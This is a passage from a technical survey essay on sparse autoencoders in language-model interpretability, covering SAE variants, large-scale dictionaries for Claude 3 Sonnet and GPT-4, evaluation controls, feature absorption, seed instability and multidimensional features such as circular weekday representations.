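Most variants of the SAE replace the ReLU or the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and use TopK, an older rule that keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. In the example, TopK with k = 2 keeps 5 and 2 and removes 1.4, so the strengths are exactly right. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly, instead of adjusting λ until they get the number they want. On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed the activation vectors better than the ReLU design at the same number of active latents, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew.

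The drawback is that TopK assigns k latents to every token, even when fewer would be enough. For example, a text only about cooking, with strength 1.4, has the activation vector (1.4, 0). Its dot products are 1.4 for cooking, 0.84 for French and −1.12 for dogs, so TopK with k = 2 would also label the text as slightly French. Gao and colleagues expect that a fixed number is not the best choice. BatchTopK, a later variant, sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more latents than others.

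JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5, the French text again yields 5, 2 and 0, with no shrinkage, and the number of active latents can vary. But the cooking text activates no latents, because 1.4 is below the threshold. The threshold is also hard to train. A tiny change in it usually has no effect on the output, so there is no gradient to show which way to move it, and researchers have to use an approximation.

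Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which are named after Russian nesting dolls, change the dictionary rather than the threshold. The first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, as must a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This is meant to keep large dictionaries from breaking general features into narrow ones, which they tend to do because a sparsity limit favors one specific latent over a general latent plus a specific one. A small dictionary has too few latents to cover every special case, so its latents have to stay general.

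All of these designs can suffer from dead latents, which stop activating during training and then contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They largely solved the problem by initializing the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder's directions and by adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

### The first dictionaries

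Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, roughly the simplest language model that has neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion of its activation vectors, and closely examined one SAE with 4,096 latents.

One latent in the dictionary responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the data were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed it at its highest observed value and prompted the model with the numbers from one to ten, the model continued in Arabic script. No single neuron matched the latent, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. The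 researchers then trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. They picked the Arabic latent because the script is easy to identify by computer, so it shows that clean latents exist but not that they are typical.

Replacing the layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%.

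Working independently, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used automatic scores to compare the latents with individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods. The latents scored far higher in early layers, but by layer 4 they only matched one of the older methods, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. They suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later latents may be harder to describe from the input because what matters is their effect on the output.

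They also tested the latents on a known behaviour, completing a sentence about two people with the right name. When they replaced the latents' activations with the values from a sentence with another name, the output moved towards that name. This took fewer changes than using directions from principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most.

### Dictionaries for commercial models

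In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

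| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Making the dictionary eight times larger therefore gave only about four times as many live latents.

The latents were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in every language the researchers list, and it responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelt variable in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model invented an error message for code that worked.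 When they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that buggy code would have produced if the bug were fixed.

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead. On a common measure, which compares the reconstructions with setting the whole activation vector to zero, the SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But setting the vector to zero damages the model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how well GPT-4 predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

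This makes it hard to claim that the GPT-4 dictionary captured most of what the layer represents. The dictionary's size is not evidence for that claim, because researchers choose it in advance. Gao and colleagues point out that an extremely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector with a single latent by having a direction for every possible vector, which would be uninformative. So 12 million live latents do not show that the layer stores 12 million features.

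### Open suites and recent work

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet because the companies keep the weights private. Open suites of SAEs for open models partly make up for this. Gao and colleagues released their code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) has more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope (2024) has 256 for an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These suites let several groups test the same latents and disagree about them in public, though the models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

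Much of the work since 2025 uses SAEs as tools to study other questions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites searches for latents specific to one language, searches for latents behind step-by-step reasoning, and ways to remove knowledge from a model, among others. The survey treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate questions. The distinction matters because, as Shi and colleagues note, the network may not use a latent that people can describe well.

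### What researchers have meant by "readable"

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to interpret a latent. One is to look at the inputs that activate it most, and the other is to change the activation vector along its direction and watch the output. Researchers have judged the resulting interpretations using human ratings, automatic scores and steering, which each test something different.

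Bricken and colleagues had one person score latents and neurons without knowing which was which. For each unit, the rater first formed a hypothesis about what it responded to. He then gave up to 14 points, based on his confidence in the hypothesis, how well it fitted the texts and the unit's effects on the output, and how specific it was. He scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but the rater was a co-author of the paper and worked alone. The neurons' score of 0 is also less certain than it looked, because Cammarata recently rated neurons much more favourably. Those ratings come from other models and a looser standard, so they don't contradict the score, but they suggest that the result depends on the rater.

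Nobody can rate millions of latents by hand, so a language model usually does it. The standard procedure comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). A language model is given texts with the latent's activations marked and writes a label. It is then given the label and new texts without the activations, and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

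The scores can help identify labels that only sound right. Among the first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues listed from one of their dictionaries, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so using that label was no better than ignoring it. The highest of the five scores was 0.57. Bricken and colleagues also had a model guess from the label which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

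A label that is too broad can also get a good score. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score because it has high recall, meaning that the word is present whenever the latent is active. But the label has low precision, because the latent is inactive on most other uses of "stop". They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

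They therefore tried a method that takes less compute, which describes a latent by short patterns of tokens and measures the precision and recall of those patterns. For one latent the precision was 0.97 and the recall 0.56, and for another they were 0.06 and 0.05. To test how much of the model people could reproduce from the explanations, they then ran GPT-2 small on activations calculated from the patterns alone. The explanations accounted for more of the model than its bigrams did, which are its predictions of each token from the one before. This is a modest result, and the method can express only very simple patterns.

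Gao and colleagues also report that many activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, do not yet fit a single meaning. They hope larger dictionaries and better training will fix this. Their hope assumes that each unit stands for something people can understand in isolation, which the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the monosemanticity assumption.

Steering tests whether a latent affects behaviour. Setting the Golden Gate latent to ten times its highest normal activation made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also set a latent for addition to five times its highest value while the model read a function that multiplies two numbers. The model then claimed that the function returns their sum, and gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2. The researchers had written the labels before they saw these results. But the activations are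 far beyond anything the model produces by itself, so the results show that the direction can cause the behaviour without showing that the model normally uses it that way. Setting a latent to zero where it is naturally active, as Bricken and colleagues did with the one for Arabic, is a better test of normal use.

### Random directions can look meaningful too

Before these dictionaries, Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google warned in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that it is easy to see meaning where there is none. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier Google language model. The top sentences often had a clear theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from another dataset. Random directions in BERT's activation space also had coherent top sentences. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of that space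 and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write.

So a list of a latent's top examples, however uniform, is weak evidence that the latent has one meaning. Researchers have used several controls since then:

- Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Weak activations fitted the labels less well. When the Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic.
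- Cunningham and colleagues scored random directions with the same procedure as their latents. The latents won clearly in early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth.
- Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, but they could not find sensible descriptions for most of the others. Training the transformer had therefore produced structure that the text alone does not explain.

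The researchers also trained their SAE without the model's output, so when a latent that responds to Arabic raises the probability of Arabic tokens, the match can't be an artefact of the training. This seems to me the best evidence that SAE features are readable, although the researchers ran the detailed checks on latents they had picked.

Better controls have not settled the matter. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. This raises the question of whether the latents are features of the network at all.

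### "Primarily an engineering problem"

Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* on 5 October 2023. At the time, Chris Olah, a co-author who had led the work on image networks, wrote on X that superposition had been his main reason to fear that mechanistic interpretability would reach a dead end. He now considered it primarily an engineering problem, hard but with less risk of fundamental failure. Anthropic made the same point about large language models in general in its plain-language summary.

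Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 latents per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the original model. They had no reliable way to measure whether an SAE had found good features, and said they were "wandering in the dark". They were also unsure whether "the correct number of features" is a meaningful idea. Neel Nanda, who reproduced the main results on another small model, found that more than half of his latents were almost never active, and that nearly all of these shared an encoder direction he could not interpret.

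Olah was largely right about the engineering. Within a year, two companies had trained dictionaries with more than ten million live latents, and the share of dead latents had fallen from 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary to 7% in OpenAI's. Doubts about measurement remained at this scale. Templeton and colleagues still had no agreed way to judge a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a stand-in.

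Bricken and colleagues also raised the concern that even if SAEs worked perfectly, people would still have to make sense of all the latents. At one minute per live latent, one person working full time would need about 100 years to go through the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which covers one point in one model. Language models can write the labels much faster, but Bricken and colleagues thought that relying on AI to understand AI might not be fully satisfying.

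## Whether the features found are the network's own

A latent can fail to match any feature of the network even if it has a clear description and changing it has the expected effect on the output. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activation vectors accurately using few latents, and many different dictionaries can do this about equally well. When researchers test SAEs on features they already know, they often find that a dictionary with a low loss misrepresents those features.

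### One feature becomes several

As a dictionary grows, a latent that stood for one property often gives way to several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of words, a property whose correct value is always known. They used the open Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for words that begin with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. A detector that used both was clearly better than one that used a single latent. This split does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and the distinction is real.

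Splitting can also happen when there is nothing further to distinguish. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. More directions allow a closer match to individual points, so the loss falls even with no more features to find. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a two-valued property, related to position in the sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

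Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite fault, which researchers call hedging. They merge features that often occur together into one latent. A merged latent can be accurate, though, if the network itself merged the features, as the toy models did with fur and ears when they had too few dimensions to represent both separately. To tell whether a merged latent is an error, one has to know whether the network merged the features too.

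### A general latent falls silent

In another Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 is active on most words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of a possible 1. Anyone who looked at its top examples would label it "begins with S", but it is not active on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

Chanin and colleagues showed that latent 1085 had taken over the information about the first letter, which they call absorption. Its direction has a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) of 0.12 with the direction that a simple classifier had learned for "begins with S", about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation vector. When the researchers set latent 1085 to zero,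 the model's score for the correct letter dropped sharply relative to the other letters. When they first removed the S component from its direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" also proved that the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards feature absorption, in which the latent for a general feature stops firing when a more specific feature is present. Let **s** be the direction for "begins with S" and **t** the direction for the word "short". Both have length one, they are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when it is active. Every input with the "short" feature also has the "begins with S" feature. An ordinary SAE has one latent that reads and writes along **s** and another that reads and writes along **t**. An absorbing SAE changes the first latent to read along **s** − **t** and the second to write along **t**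 + **s**. Both SAEs reconstruct the input exactly, but when both features are active, the absorbing SAE uses one latent instead of two and so incurs a smaller sparsity penalty.

| Word | Activation vector | Latents, ordinary SAE | Penalty | Latents, absorbing SAE | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | **s** | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | **s** + **t** | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Both SAEs rebuild both vectors exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. The average penalty is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the ordinary SAE and 0.25 for the absorbing one. An SAE that absorbs only to a degree δ between 0 and 1 has a penalty of 0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ), so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss and training can reach it gradually. Chanin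 and colleagues found that an SAE trained on such data showed absorption, while one trained on data with independent features recovered all of them perfectly.

The calculation gives the absorbing latent a direction of length √2, but the standard design fixes the length at one. If we shorten the direction to length one, the latent's activation on "short", and therefore the penalty, rises to √2, or about 1.41. This is still less than 2, so absorption keeps a smaller advantage. SAEs that limit the number of active latents have no such penalty, but absorption still frees a place for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues found it in those designs too.

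Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The average rate reached about 35%, according to Shi and colleagues, who caution that it depends on hand-set thresholds and a single spelling task. Chanin and colleagues think they probably undercounted, because their measure misses cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. Absorption is a concern for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, for example, because the latent's top examples could look perfect even though it misses other cases.

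### Another training run, another dictionary

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a matched pair as shared if the two latents' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their directions did too.

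Two SAEs trained with different random seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of their latents. For a layer of Llama 3 8B and 131,000 latents, the two SAEs shared 30%. With nine seeds for the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A single run therefore misses properties that another run finds.

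The overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds depends on their design and size. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design and its L1 penalty than with TopK, and less overlap as dictionaries grew. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two seeds. According to Shi and colleagues, the exception in that study was an SAE trained only to preserve the model's output, which learned different features each time.

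*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independent run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing the activation vectors and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they covered the same few dimensions in every run. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions. Many differences between seeds would then come from SAEs dividing up the same information differently.

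A latent may also be a compound. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2. According to Shi and colleagues, its 2,304 latents explained about 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each. In related work, several of the same researchers used this technique to break a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Compounds arise from the sparsity penalty, which is lower for one active latent for Einstein than for three for his attributes. However, breaking up a direction does not show that the model uses the parts. The second SAE was trained on the first one's weights, and the decomposition was not tested by changing the model's activations.

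If many latents are combinations of features, the size of a dictionary is even weaker evidence of how many features a layer stores, since an SAE could have a latent for each person even if the model represents people by combining attributes.

### Tests with known answers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a true direction as found if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was at least 0.8.

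When all the features were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. The researchers suggest that TopK's fixed limit on the number of active features for each input makes training less likely to settle on a different solution.

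In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE that misses a rare feature makes errors on very few inputs, so its loss barely rises.

The test was hard. Sparse optimisation needs about k log(d/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. Here that is 20 × log(160), or about 101, almost exactly the 100 available. A simple dot product would pick up interference of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 on a signal of about 1. Despite the crowded layer, TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions and that the other three designs failed to use it.

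Board games offer a test on a network that has learned something by itself. A transformer trained only on lists of chess moves has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves, and researchers can calculate the true position at any point. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on such models and scored them in two ways. Coverage is how well single latents detect each property of the board, and board reconstruction is how well groups of precise latents recover the position in new games. Shi and colleagues give the following results for chess:

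| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on an untrained model of the same design | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs found information that the network had learned from the games, since SAEs on the untrained model scored far lower. They also missed a good deal of information that simple probes could detect. Probes find little information about the board in early layers, yet an SAE on the first layer scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. That score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces still on their starting squares, whose positions are easy to guess without any knowledge of the game.

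### Dictionaries with random directions

For language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether SAEs could get high scores without learning much. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three kinds of handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
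- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the thresholds and directions learn.

The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a named concept, such as the language of a text; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris.

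| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also described 200 latents of each SAE and then predicted from each description which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a good probing score can come from the SAE's size alone.

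No single restricted SAE matched the trained one on everything. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but was far behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any other direction that training favours. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which lowers that maximum from 0.6 to about 0.3, the scores were still 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for causal editing.

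Shi and colleagues add that in the other two layers tested, causal editing doesn't distinguish trained SAEs from handicapped ones, since both score around 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. That seems right, because a test that a nearly random dictionary passes can't show whether a trained one has found the network's features.

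### What the dictionaries leave out

Researchers call the part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild its residual, or dark matter. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the residual shrinks as dictionaries grow. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the curve that fitted best, as Shi and colleagues report it, was

unexplained share of the variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317),

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 19% unexplained. That last figure extends the curve beyond the sizes anyone measured, so it may be wrong, and in any case it would be a limit of this kind of SAE and not of every method.

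The residual has some structure. Engels and colleagues could predict 70–95% of the variation in its size across tokens from the activation vector, and larger dictionaries tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Some of the residual could consist of rare features that the SAE never learned, and some could come from the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Engels and colleagues also consider a dense part, active on most inputs, that no method looking for sparse features would capture.

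The share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained does not measure how much it misses of what matters to the model. In the study of end-to-end training, the direction with the highest variance at one point in the network had almost no effect on the output beyond the first token of a text. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the output used two. A direction with little variance can also have a large effect on the output, so a small residual does not guarantee that an SAE has captured what the network uses.

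### Probes and prompting

If SAE latents were the network's features, one might expect them to be good at detecting concepts and at steering the model. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, trained on the raw activation vectors. They chose conditions in which a good list of features should help, such as little training data, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. Adding them to a set of other classifiers did not reliably improve performance.

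Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues report that simple directions, such as the difference between the average activation vectors with and without a concept, were better than SAE latents at detecting concepts. For steering, the best method was asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues had to use an SAE trained on a different version of the model, which may have put the SAE at a disadvantage.

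In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. It continued some work on SAEs, releasing Gemma Scope 2 that December.

These comparisons favour methods that are given the target in advance. A probe for French needs examples of French, while an SAE can turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for. None of the comparisons measured how well SAEs do that. A latent that detects a concept less well than a probe may also still be related to the network's feature. Absorption alone would make the latent a worse detector, because it would miss words like "short".

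### Repairs and better tests

Matryoshka SAEs address the mechanism of absorption because their first few thousand latents are trained to reconstruct each activation vector without the others. Suppose this group includes the latent for "begins with S" but not the one for "short". If the "begins with S" latent did not activate on "short", the group's reconstruction would lose the S direction and its error would rise, so training tends to keep the latent active.

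On SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues with more than 200 dictionaries, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of eight measures at the largest dictionary size. Absorption worsened with size for every other design. A later audit advised against using two of the eight measures but did not examine the absorption measure. However, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the other two weak designs on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also observe that the nested structure imposes a hierarchy, so finding one in the results does not show that the network uses it.

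Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Makelov and colleagues used a task in which the model completes a sentence about two people with the right name, and researchers know what information it needs to do so. They tested whether changing a few latents could have the same effect as replacing the activation vector with one from a different sentence. SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. The chess experiments also have a clear control, the untrained network. Both tests require researchers to know the answer in advance, which is possible only for narrow tasks and small models.

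Another reply is that latents can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than the one true list of features. This fits the results on shared subspaces and removes much of the worry that different seeds produce different latents. If two dictionaries both correctly predict the effect of changing a latent, a researcher can use either.

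But this reply does not cover every failure. Someone who relies on latent 6510 to detect words that begin with S will miss "short", whatever they think features are. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the main uses of SAEs involve labelling and changing latents one at a time, so it would not be enough for a group of latents to be meaningful together. Some safety proposals require even more, because they involve checking every feature in a model to confirm, for instance, that the model will never lie. Such a check needs a complete list of features, and an SAE that misses interpretable latents found with another seed doesn't provide one.

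### Failures of the method and facts about the network

Most of these failures don't come from superposition. In the absorption calculation, the two features have directions at right angles and as many dimensions as they need, so the same SAE would give the same misleading result for a network with no overlapping features. The failure comes from combining a sparsity penalty with features that imply one another. Splitting, in the example with two clouds of points, also comes from the training objective.

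In the tests with known answers, the problem was also in the method. On the artificial data with equally common features, one SAE design found nearly every direction while another found three, so the data did contain the directions. In the chess model, single latents covered less than half of what probes read almost perfectly. These cases are evidence against step 4 of the argument for intrinsic opacity, because people could read the features with a better method. The evidence is weaker for language models, because probes work only for properties that someone has already named.

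These results contradict the claim that SAEs already recover most of what a network represents. But particular latents, such as the one for Arabic script in the one-layer model, do track something the network learned and uses. The evidence is that removing them damages the expected behaviour, and that SAEs on untrained networks do not find the same structure.

Two of the findings may concern the networks themselves. If part of the residual is dense, a layer contains more than sparse features. If unstable latents keep covering the same few dimensions in different ways, the network may be using those dimensions as a unit, with no preferred direction inside them for an SAE to find.

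## Features that are not single directions

If separate SAE runs cover the same few dimensions with different directions, the network may be using those dimensions as a unit. That would contradict an assumption shared by both sides of the dispute, that an activation vector is a sum of one-dimensional features. The argument for opacity relies on the number of overlapping directions, and dictionary methods search for those directions. But language models appear to store some things as points on circles or curves.

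### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a layer represents the day of the week in two dimensions. Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is a seventh of a turn further around a circle, so Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Rotating the plane by three sevenths of a turn moves every day to the one three days later. With seven unrelated directions, the network would need a separate rule for each day.

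*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* counts several dimensions as a single feature only if they are irreducible. They are reducible if some rotation splits their coordinates into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as separate directions for breeds of dog. The coordinates of a point on the unit circle are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Real data never fit the definition exactly, so the researchers scored how close each candidate came to splitting.

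"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates for multidimensional features. Since an SAE needs several latents with similar directions to cover a circle, the paper grouped latents by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. Three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small showed days, months and years of the twentieth century in order around a circle, and they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by the paper's score for multidimensional features. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

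The researchers then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 month questions and 31 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 has the circles but got almost every question wrong. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation vector from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced the part of the vector outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a question about the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the center.

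### One circle or seven directions?

These interventions show that the models use the position on the circle, but seven one-dimensional features pointing to the corners of a heptagon would produce the same results, because a readout that picks the day with the largest dot product also depends only on the angle. The seven features would be in superposition, and a ReLU could separate them because only one is active at a time. The dot product of Monday's vector with Tuesday's direction is 0.62, so a bias of about −0.62 leaves 0.38 for the right day and zero for the other six.

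Prieto and colleagues showed how training could put such features in calendar order. They trained the kind of autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used, but on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network had to compress this list and rebuild it. January occurs more often alongside December and February than alongside August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, although the task only required the network to rebuild the list.

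In this network, overlap can make the readout more accurate. Suppose that "December" and "Christmas" share a single dimension, each with weight 0.71. If a text contains both, the activation is 1.41 and each word reads out as 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, the correct value, with half of each reading coming from the other word. If only one word occurs, both read out as 0.5, so the arrangement works only for words that usually occur together. Weight decay favours sharing because the squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if the words were stored separately.

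Prieto and colleagues found this effect for words about the Beatles. The network could hardly recover "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but recovered more than half of the word's variance in real passages. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover it. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false detections of "Beatles" when those other words occurred without it.

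Shapes can also arise without such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned a map, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates even of cities not used to fit it. Accuracy was 98% originally, 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinates, and 22% when they removed them. The network had stored two continuous quantities, so the map was not a by-product of words occurring together. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. The cause is harder to settle for weekdays in a language model, because weekdays occur together in text and the model also has to calculate with them.

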